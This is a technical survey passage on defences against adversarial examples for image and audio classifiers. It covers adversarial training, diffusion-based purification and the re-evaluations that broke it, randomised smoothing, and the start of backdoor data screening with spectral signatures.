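Adversarial training in its basic form never shows the model an untouched image. TRADES, a variant by Zhang and colleagues, separates two kinds of error. Some images are wrong before any attack, and others are right but so close to the border between classes that a small perturbation pushes them across. TRADES has one term for each:

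$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on untouched images. The second penalises any change in the model's answer under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The second term does not use the true label, so a wrong answer that stays the same under attack adds no penalty there. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability matters relative to clean accuracy.

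Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, with a single other class taking the rest. A second model gives it 0.7 and 0.65. The clean losses are 0.11 and 0.36, and the divergences between clean and attacked predictions are 0.23 and 0.006. The total TRADES loss is lower for the first model when $\beta=1$ (0.33 against 0.36), but lower for the second when $\beta=6$ (0.39 against 1.46).

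Basic adversarial training can outperform TRADES. When Amini and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with each method, basic adversarial training reached 84.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 83.0% and 47.0% for TRADES. They report only one value of $\beta$, 0.6, which gives stability little weight, so the result may not hold at other settings. Both methods remain standard points of comparison. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods, includes them among the baselines for its adversarial training task.

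### Overfitting, data and compute

A model can become more robust on its training images than on new ones. One of the leading CIFAR-10 models that Amini and colleagues examined has 99.2% clean accuracy on training images and 93.3% on test images, a gap of about 6 points. Under attack, its accuracy is 93.4% on training images and 73.9% on test images, a gap of almost 20 points.

Robust overfitting occurs when, past a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that stopping training at the right moment recovers much of the lost accuracy. Amini and colleagues similarly kept the version of their ResNet-18 from the epoch with the best robust accuracy, but they chose it on the test set, which slightly inflates their result. A separate validation set would avoid this.

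Defenders can address the cause by training on more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model can generate as many more as the defender is able to train on. According to Wang and colleagues, record-setting work on CIFAR-10 added 50 million generated images. One of the resulting models, by Zekai Wang and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 70.69%, according to figures used in *Auto-ART* (2026). A leading model from 2019 reached 59.53%, according to the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

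Wang and colleagues tested how far scale helps on ImageNet with AdvXL, a system that trains large vision transformers on up to about a billion web images. These images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the image model to match each perturbed image to its caption. The results below use a budget of 4/255 and a 20-step attack. "L" and "H" are a large and a huge transformer, and ImageNet-21K is a larger dataset that contains the usual ImageNet.

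| Model | Training data | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | ImageNet | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| H | ImageNet | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| L | ImageNet-21K, same number of training samples | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| H | DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion web images) | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

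With ImageNet alone, the larger model was no more robust than the smaller one, but it did better with ImageNet-21K. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which wider and deeper networks were more robust, and these results suggest that extra capacity needs extra data to improve robustness. Clean and robust accuracy both rise sharply in the last row, so the conflict between them is partly due to a shortage of data and compute.

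### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. The most robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both use MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues added to other teams' models. The table also shows those models without MeanSparse, and the largest AdvXL model, whose score comes from the AdvXL paper.

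| Model | Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 points |
| The same with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 18.3 points |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 19.4 points |
| The same with MeanSparse | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.7 points |
| AdvXL, largest model | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 12.9 points |

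The best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, even though the task has only ten classes and the perturbations leave the images easily recognisable. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top model's accuracy under attack is only 44.8%. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind newer work. It also omits some older results, such as AdvXL's ImageNet figure, which appeared some months before MeanSparse's and is almost 9 points above the listed record.

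AutoAttack is not designed around any particular defence. For plain adversarial training this matters less than it did for detectors, because the defence is entirely in the weights and a white-box attack computes its gradients on those weights. MeanSparse is different. It adds an operation before each activation function that replaces a feature by its average whenever the two are close:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

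Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over the training set, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the blocked range. Small changes within that range don't affect the output, but the gradient there is also zero, so gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, so they also tested it against a gradient-free attack, under which it still improved robustness, and an adaptive attack that favours perturbations the operation cannot block. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 51.6% without MeanSparse and at worst 53.6% with it at a moderate setting. This supports a real gain, but the adaptive attack was tested on this small network and not on RobustBench's leading models. The 73.7% and 59.6% measured without MeanSparse are therefore safer estimates of those models' robust accuracy.

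### Making CLIP's image encoder robust

Training a large model adversarially from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some defenders fine-tune an existing model instead, often CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors so that a picture's vector lies close to that of its caption. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Many vision-language models also use CLIP's image encoder, so making that encoder robust could protect several systems.

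TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes the image encoder $\phi$ with adversarial images and class captions. If $t_k$ is the text vector for class $k$, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,t_k)/\tau)} .$$

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors align, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between captions. The inner step searches for the perturbation that maximises this loss, and the outer step trains the model to match the perturbed image to the right caption. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of about 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, at a small perturbation budget of 1/255. AdvXL uses a closely related loss at a much larger scale, with the text encoder frozen.

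TeCoA needs labels, and it only asks that an image be closer to the right class caption than to the others. An encoder can meet that demand while losing details that a vision-language model needs, such as the colour of the dog. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original encoder and solves

$$\min_\phi\; \sum_x\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

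FARE trains a new encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. A vision-language model built on the original encoder can then use the new one without retraining. However, the new encoder also inherits the original's mistakes, because FARE uses the original vectors as training targets.

### Sound, and a doubtful member of the family

Adversarial training needs little adjustment for sound. Wen and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues on audio classifiers, which combines three elements. The first is a budget in the L2 norm that corresponds to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio:

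$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \text{decibels}.$$

A perturbation with a tenth of the recording's norm has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and one with a hundredth has 40. Using this ratio ties the budget to how loud the noise is relative to the recording, whereas a fixed limit per sample would allow the same noise in a whisper as in a shout. The second element is adversarial training with APGD, a form of projected gradient ascent that adjusts its own step size. The third is CutMix, an ordinary data augmentation method that replaces part of one training example with part of another and mixes their labels in proportion. It gives adversarial training more varied examples. Wen and colleagues give no robust accuracies, so their results can't be compared with those on images.

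The wavelet classifier mentioned earlier, by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, falls outside the working definition of an optimisation-based defence, but there is an argument for including it. Its wavelet transform describes how the signal varies at different time scales, and a support vector machine (SVM) classifies the result. A linear SVM chooses the border that leaves the widest margin between two classes, and the distance from an input to the border is

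$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2} .$$

This distance equals the size of the smallest L2 perturbation that flips the decision. In the two-weight example it is $0.7/\sqrt5\approx0.31$. Training an SVM therefore rewards a kind of resistance.

However, the SVM measures that distance in the features it receives, and a wide margin there need not mean a wide margin in the sound itself. The training also involves no attack, and every SVM maximises its margin. The protection Esmaeilpour and colleagues claim comes from their choice of representation and classifier, so their design fits better under robust architecture, and its results are not evidence for adversarial training.

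### The costs

Each step of the inner search requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With ten steps plus the update, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. The defender does this extra computation only once per model, because the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design.

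Training with a single large step takes much less computation, but the network may learn to withstand only that step and remain vulnerable to a longer search, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, the single-step method N-FGSM reached 22.7% robust accuracy and ten-step training reached 23.8%. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0%, while ten-step training retained 4.1%.

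AdvXL also saves compute by training mostly on small images with one attack step, then briefly on full-size images with three. In a test on a smaller model, the brief final stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. The largest AdvXL model still took about 15 times the compute of the previous best ImageNet model, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 20 times more without the shortcuts.

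Training a model for robustness permanently lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. Differences in training recipes affect these averages, but *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) also reports a loss of about 10 points for its own models. The top RobustBench models trail the best ordinary classifiers of any design by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

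Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Of the two ResNet-18s in the first table, the standard network is 9.8 points more accurate on clean images, and the robust one is 49.1 points more accurate on attacked images if every attacker uses the full 8/255. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is the better choice only when more than about 17% of inputs are attacks. Few services are attacked nearly that often. The case for adversarial training is therefore strongest where one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, as when a false command unlocks a door.

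## How does purification remove an adversarial perturbation?

Purification puts a cleaning step $P$ in front of the classifier $f$, so that the system computes $f(P(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. Unlike adversarial training, it does not change the classifier. A defender can attach one purifier to many existing models, and most purifiers need no examples of the attack. Defenders also use purifiers against backdoor triggers and, as in DiffCAP, on images given to vision-language models. Purification is difficult because $P$ receives only the attacked input and has to separate the perturbation from the picture or sound.

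### Simple transforms and early generative purifiers

The transforms that feature squeezing and WaveGuard use for detection, such as bit-depth reduction and filtering, can also purify inputs. The defender keeps only the model's answer to the transformed input, rather than comparing it with the answer to the original. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice, can also purify images.

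Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. An attacker who raises a pixel from 100 to 108 achieves nothing, because both values round to 96. But raising a pixel from 108 to 116 changes the rounded value from 96 to 128, so the purifier turns a change of 8 into a change of 32. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can concentrate on pixels whose values are close to a rounding threshold.

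Rounding also ignores what real images look like. Generative purifiers try to supply that knowledge. As *DiffAttack* (2023) summarises the early work, Defense-GAN restores clean images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), and PixelDefend purifies with an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Defense-GAN's generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. Given a suspicious image $x$, the purifier searches for

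$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

and hands $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. If the generator can produce only natural-looking images, its closest match should lack the perturbation. However, some natural-looking images also fool the classifier, and an attacker can look for an input that leads the search to one of those.

### Hidden gradients

These defences did well in their original tests largely because the attacks in those tests relied on gradients. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow, as with MeanSparse. In Defense-GAN, the gradient must pass through the whole inner search, where it can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. A purifier that adds random noise gives a different gradient on every run. In each case the attack fails, although a perturbation well within the budget may still fool the system.

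*Obfuscated Gradients*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven, including a set of image transforms, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, depended on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and Defense-GAN partly by replacing the missing gradient with a usable estimate.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) lists later results under an attack of this kind. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, PixelDefend has 95% clean accuracy but only 9% robust accuracy. A method that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image has 94% clean accuracy and 15% robust accuracy.

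They also tested purifiers on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, with a perturbation size of 16/255. Three generative purifiers kept clean accuracy above 97%, but their robust accuracy was between 0% and 26%. A fourth reached 75% robust accuracy, with a lower clean accuracy of 94%. A purifier that reproduces its input faithfully tends to reproduce the perturbation too.

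### DiffPure, step by step

Nie and colleagues' own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model that somebody has already trained on clean images. It first buries the perturbation in random noise, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. For an attacked image $x_a$, it works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Shrink the image slightly and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:
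$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon .$$
3. Remove the noise in small steps of size $\Delta$, running $t$ from $t^*$ back to 0:
$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat{x}+2s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\big]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z .$$
4. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

The function $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, and $\beta$ sets how fast. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Each step moves the image in that direction and adds a little fresh noise $z$. With $t^*=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.001$, DiffPure takes 100 steps.

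At $t^*=0.1$, with the usual noise schedule, pixel values are scaled to about 95% of their original size and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models commonly rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise in each pixel value is therefore about five times as large as the perturbation. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. A denoiser trained only on clean images with added noise should then treat an attacked image with added noise in much the same way.

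After DiffPure adds noise, about 95% of the perturbation remains, spread over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image (three per pixel). If every value has changed by the full 8/255, the perturbation shifts the image by about ten standard deviations of the noise along the perturbation's own direction, so a pattern that is invisible in each pixel can still be strong across the whole image. DiffPure succeeds when the denoiser does not treat that pattern as part of the picture, but an attacker who knows the denoiser can search for a pattern that it will treat as part of the picture.

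Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 reached a reported 70.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9%.

AudioPure does the same for sound. It adds noise to the waveform, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on recordings, and passes the result to the recogniser. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) lists AudioPure among the direct descendants of DiffPure. In the household example, the added noise would cover the computed hiss, and the model would rebuild "play some jazz" from what remained audible.

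### How much noise?

Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, while too much erases the content. Nie and colleagues express this as a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original $x$, which holds with high probability:

$$\|\hat{x}(0)-x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*) .$$

Here $\gamma$ grows with the noise level, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The last two terms are the damage purification itself can do. The bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where it equals the size of the perturbation. It therefore explains why the noise must stay moderate, but it does not prove that purification ever brings an image closer to the original.

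In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a strong adaptive attack at 8/255. They count noise in steps, and 1,000 steps would turn an image into pure noise.

| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 89.8% | 47.9% |
| 150 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that, as more noise is added, robust accuracy rises until about 200 diffusion steps and then falls. Nie and colleagues, using a weaker attack, had found that the best level for this kind of perturbation was the equivalent of 75 steps. Defending against stronger attacks evidently requires more noise, which lowers clean accuracy further.

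GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, tries to avoid that sacrifice by pulling the image back towards the input during denoising. Lee and Kim compared three versions. Without guidance, clean accuracy was 87.7% and robust accuracy 38.4%. Guidance by pixel differences gave 90.0% and 24.1%, and guidance by a measure of structural similarity gave 93.8% and 6.9%. Robust accuracy falls because guidance towards the input also restores the perturbation it contains. An older attack that skipped the purifier's gradient had not revealed this loss, since all three versions had a robust accuracy between 74% and 76% under it.

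*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each input, based on the size of the estimated score, and shows that this allows a wider range of purified outputs than one shared level. This flexibility could reduce damage to clean images, but it also gives the attacker a way to manipulate the noise level, since the score depends on the input.

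### When does noise give a guarantee?

Randomised smoothing turns random noise into a provable defence. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that a noisy copy receives the leading class and the runner-up. No perturbation can change the answer if

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

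The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$.

The proof reduces the problem to one dimension. Draw an axis in the direction of $\delta$, and write $d$ for the length of $\delta$. The noisy copies of the clean input form a bell curve centred on 0 along this axis, and those of the attacked input form the same curve centred on $d$. The worst case for the defender is a classifier that gives the leading class only to copies at the low end, below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. After the shift, the probability of the leading class falls to

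$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-d/\sigma\big).$$

Likewise, the runner-up gains most if its copies all lie at the high end. Its probability then rises to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_2)+d/\sigma\big).$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse. The leading class remains the most probable as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-d/\sigma$ is greater than $\Phi^{-1}(p_2)+d/\sigma$, which simplifies to $d < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$.

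With $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the guaranteed radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the leading class's probability to 0.61 and raise the runner-up's to 0.39, so the prediction would not change.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing them all by that much gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255\approx1.74$. With the same probabilities, a guarantee would need $\sigma\approx1.36$, so the standard deviation of the noise would exceed the whole range from black to white. Few classifiers could still recognise 90% of the noisy copies, so $p_1$ would fall and the required noise would rise further.

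DiffPure's noise at $t^*=0.1$ corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.17 on this scale. Even if DiffPure took a vote over many noisy copies and 90% of them agreed, the certified radius would be about 0.22, an eighth of the perturbation's length. The evidence for its robustness at 8/255 has therefore come only from tests.

The noise needed for a guarantee is also a problem for audio. In WaveGuard's tests, peak changes of 81 on a scale of 32,768 could fool an undefended speech recogniser. If every sample in one second of audio (16,000 samples) changed by that much, a guarantee with the same probabilities would need noise at about a quarter of full scale, which would drown out most speech.

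Denoised smoothing combines purification with the robustness proof from randomised smoothing. The defender adds noise to the input, removes it with a denoiser, classifies the result with an ordinary classifier, and repeats this many times. The proof holds for any function applied to the noisy input, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, with a single denoising step. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against every perturbation up to length 0.5. On CIFAR-10, with a fine-tuned classifier, they certified about 65% at length 0.5 and about 35% at 1.0.

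These accuracies hold against any attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, but the radius is small. A change of 4/255 to every value of a 224×224 colour image has length 6.1, about twelve times the radius certified on ImageNet. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also object that certification takes thousands of noisy samples per input, which rules it out for many products.

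### What the re-evaluations found

DiffPure's measured robustness fell as the tests improved. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Test | What the test did | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, with gradients from a numerical solver | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | A longer search, with gradients through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | The full gradient, 200 attack steps, 20 random runs per step | 45.8% |
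| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, failure if any of ten purifications fails | 17.2% |

Nie and colleagues, like Lee and Kim, used a WideResNet-28-10 here, while Kassis and colleagues used the larger WideResNet-70-16, for which Lee and Kim had measured 51.1%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computed exact gradients and found both DiffPure and GDMP weaker than claimed.

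Poor gradients account for most of the first drop. DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times per image, and storing every intermediate result to compute an exact gradient takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and is only as accurate as the solver. Lee and Kim computed the gradient through a purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps, which lowered robust accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8% under the same type of attack. In their tests, AutoAttack was also weaker against DiffPure than a plain gradient search that averaged over the purifier's randomness. The original comparison with adversarially trained models used AutoAttack, so it favoured the purifier.

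Software errors also made the defence look stronger than it was. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding in one common tool made the network run at slightly different noise levels during the gradient computation than during purification. After they fixed several such errors and reran DiffHammer, an existing attack, robust accuracy fell from 22.7% to 10.2%. They counted an image as lost if any of ten purifications failed.

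The worst case was MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was about 92%. Earlier software ignored the guidance when it computed gradients, although guidance was the only path from the input to the output. When the gradients included that path, robust accuracy was 26% to 28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Defenders had mistaken a missing gradient for robustness, nearly six years after *Obfuscated Gradients* described that error.

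Another problem is that most tests purified the final attacked image only once. If the purifier fails on that image 20% of the time, a single test will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis and colleagues adopted it.

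The relevant number depends on the product. If a system locks the attacker out after one failure, a single purification per image gives a fair estimate of the average risk. Part of the drop to 17.2% comes from the strictness of the any-of-ten rule, which Kassis and colleagues applied at every step of the attack, giving the attacker far more than ten chances in all. But an attacker can usually retry against a spam filter, and even the 39.5% under a majority vote is far below the original claim.

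The new tests by Li and colleagues also show that randomness contributes much less to DiffPure's robustness than earlier results suggested. Nie and colleagues had compared DiffPure's random denoising steps with a version that adds no fresh noise, and measured robust accuracy of 70.6% with the randomness and 39.9% without it. In a similar comparison, Li and colleagues measured 45.8% and 41.2%. Most of the apparent benefit in the earlier results came from randomness interfering with the attack.

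Kassis and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the failures. The denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attack with accurate gradients steers it towards natural-looking images of the wrong class. DiffPure was designed on the assumption that a diffusion model produces only natural images, so an attacker could at best get a perturbation through it unremoved. Their theorem describes the steering as the attacker changing the denoiser's weights, which is misleading because the weights stay fixed. Placing a denoiser in front of the classifier still gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

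They then limited the attacker by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a pixel budget. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise in individual pixels does little to hide. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet. These changes can exceed 8/255, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for attacks held to that limit, but they weaken the claim that a purifier works against any form of attack. Kassis and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but accuracy under this attack was still only 0.8%.

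DiffPure remains effective against attackers who do not know about it. Nie and colleagues crafted adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, which misclassified all of them. With DiffPure in front, the same classifier labelled 89.6% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 67.0% on ImageNet, close to its accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Li and colleagues ran four attacks that used only the model's outputs or a substitute model. DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained model.

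### Repairs

Lee and Kim's fix is to purify the input eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and to combine ten runs of this process. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.8% to 55.8%, compared with 66.0% for an adversarially trained model of the same size under a comparable attack. Eight rounds are too many to compute an exact gradient through, so Lee and Kim attacked their defence using a shortened version of it. The 55.8% is therefore probably too high.

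ADBM, the repair by Li and colleagues, changes the denoiser itself. An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove only the noise that its trainers added, and has no reason to remove the perturbation underneath. Li and colleagues fine-tune it on attacked images, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\varepsilon + c_t\,\delta - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\big\|^2, \qquad c_t=\frac{\alpha(t^*)\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}{(1-\alpha(t^*))\sqrt{\alpha(t)}} .$$

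Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of what to remove from the noisy image $x_t$. In ordinary training, $c_t$ is zero and the target is the noise alone. ADBM adds the perturbation $\delta$, multiplied by $c_t$, to the target. $c_t$ is about 2.9 at the starting noise level of $t^*=0.1$ and shrinks to zero as the image becomes clean.

Li and colleagues find $\delta$ by running a short attack through the denoiser and a frozen classifier, then train the denoiser to undo that attack. This takes about a tenth as many training steps as the original diffusion model. ADBM is a purifier because it cleans the input, but it is also an optimisation-based defence because the defender obtains it through training.

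They compared ADBM with DiffPure and with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Zekai Wang and colleagues. ADBM and the CIFAR-10 model were both trained only on L-infinity perturbations. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
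| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training does far better against the kind of perturbation it was trained on but far worse against the other two. ADBM improves on DiffPure by 2.5 to 5.5 points in every attacked column, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Li and colleagues also prove that a one-step ADBM purifier recovers the clean image exactly if its training loss reaches zero. No real network reaches zero loss, and a low loss on training perturbations does not imply a low loss on one that an attacker later computes against the finished purifier.

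Nie and colleagues reported gains from putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but under Lee and Kim's stronger attack the combination did worse than the classifier alone. One such classifier scored 69.0% without purification, 58.2% with 100 noise steps and 53.0% with 200.

*TARO* (2026) introduces a newer diffusion purifier and tests it against the smooth-change attack by Kassis and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a close relative of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both scored 0.0%, while TARO remained substantially more robust. These results come from TARO's own designers. They also tested TARO on images crafted against the DiffPure relative, but this is a weak test because those images were not built to defeat TARO.

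### The time per input

Purification adds computing time for every input. On a single V100 graphics card, Nie and colleagues needed 10.6 seconds to purify and classify a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, about 190 times as long as the 0.055 seconds for classification alone. An ImageNet image at $t^*=0.15$ took 17.1 seconds, compared with 0.062 seconds without purification. They concluded that DiffPure was unsuitable for real-time tasks.

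Denoising has since become much faster. Li and colleagues used a sampler that takes fewer, larger steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.2% with five steps and 43.0% with one, while ADBM's was 47.7% with five and 45.7% with one. Since the time is roughly proportional to the number of steps, one step should take about a tenth of a second on Nie and colleagues' hardware. A majority vote multiplies the computation, by 10 or 128 in Kassis and colleagues' tests, although a graphics card can process many copies at once.

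The slow version also took a lot of computation to test. The attack by Li and colleagues runs the denoiser 400,000 times for one image with 100 denoising steps. This helps explain why the weaker tests went unchallenged at first and why most of the re-evaluations use only 256 or 512 images.

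## How can poisoned data and triggered inputs be detected?

A backdoor attack gives the defender two chances to catch it, first in the training set and later when an input contains the trigger.

To screen training data, a defender needs the data and enough computing power to train a model on it. Most methods train a throwaway model on the suspect data, examine how it represents each sample, remove the suspicious samples and train again. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot screen its training data this way. Screening also doesn't help against an attacker who edits the weights directly. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that such tampering may leave no trace in the data. Screening inputs while the model is in use requires only the running model and usually a few clean samples.

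False positives matter less when filtering training data than when filtering inputs to a deployed model, because a model trained on 99% of the clean data is usually about as good as one trained on all of it.

### Spectral signatures

A trigger can be as small as one pixel, so the raw images reveal little. However, a network trained on poisoned data learns that the trigger alone predicts the label, and its features come to emphasise the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find poisoned images. Their method does the following for each class:

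1. Compute the features $h(x_i)$ of every training image with that label, and their mean $\bar h$.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most.
3. Give each image the score $\big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned.

The defender then retrains from scratch. The method works if $v$ points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the mean features of the two groups. The covariance of the whole class is

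$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

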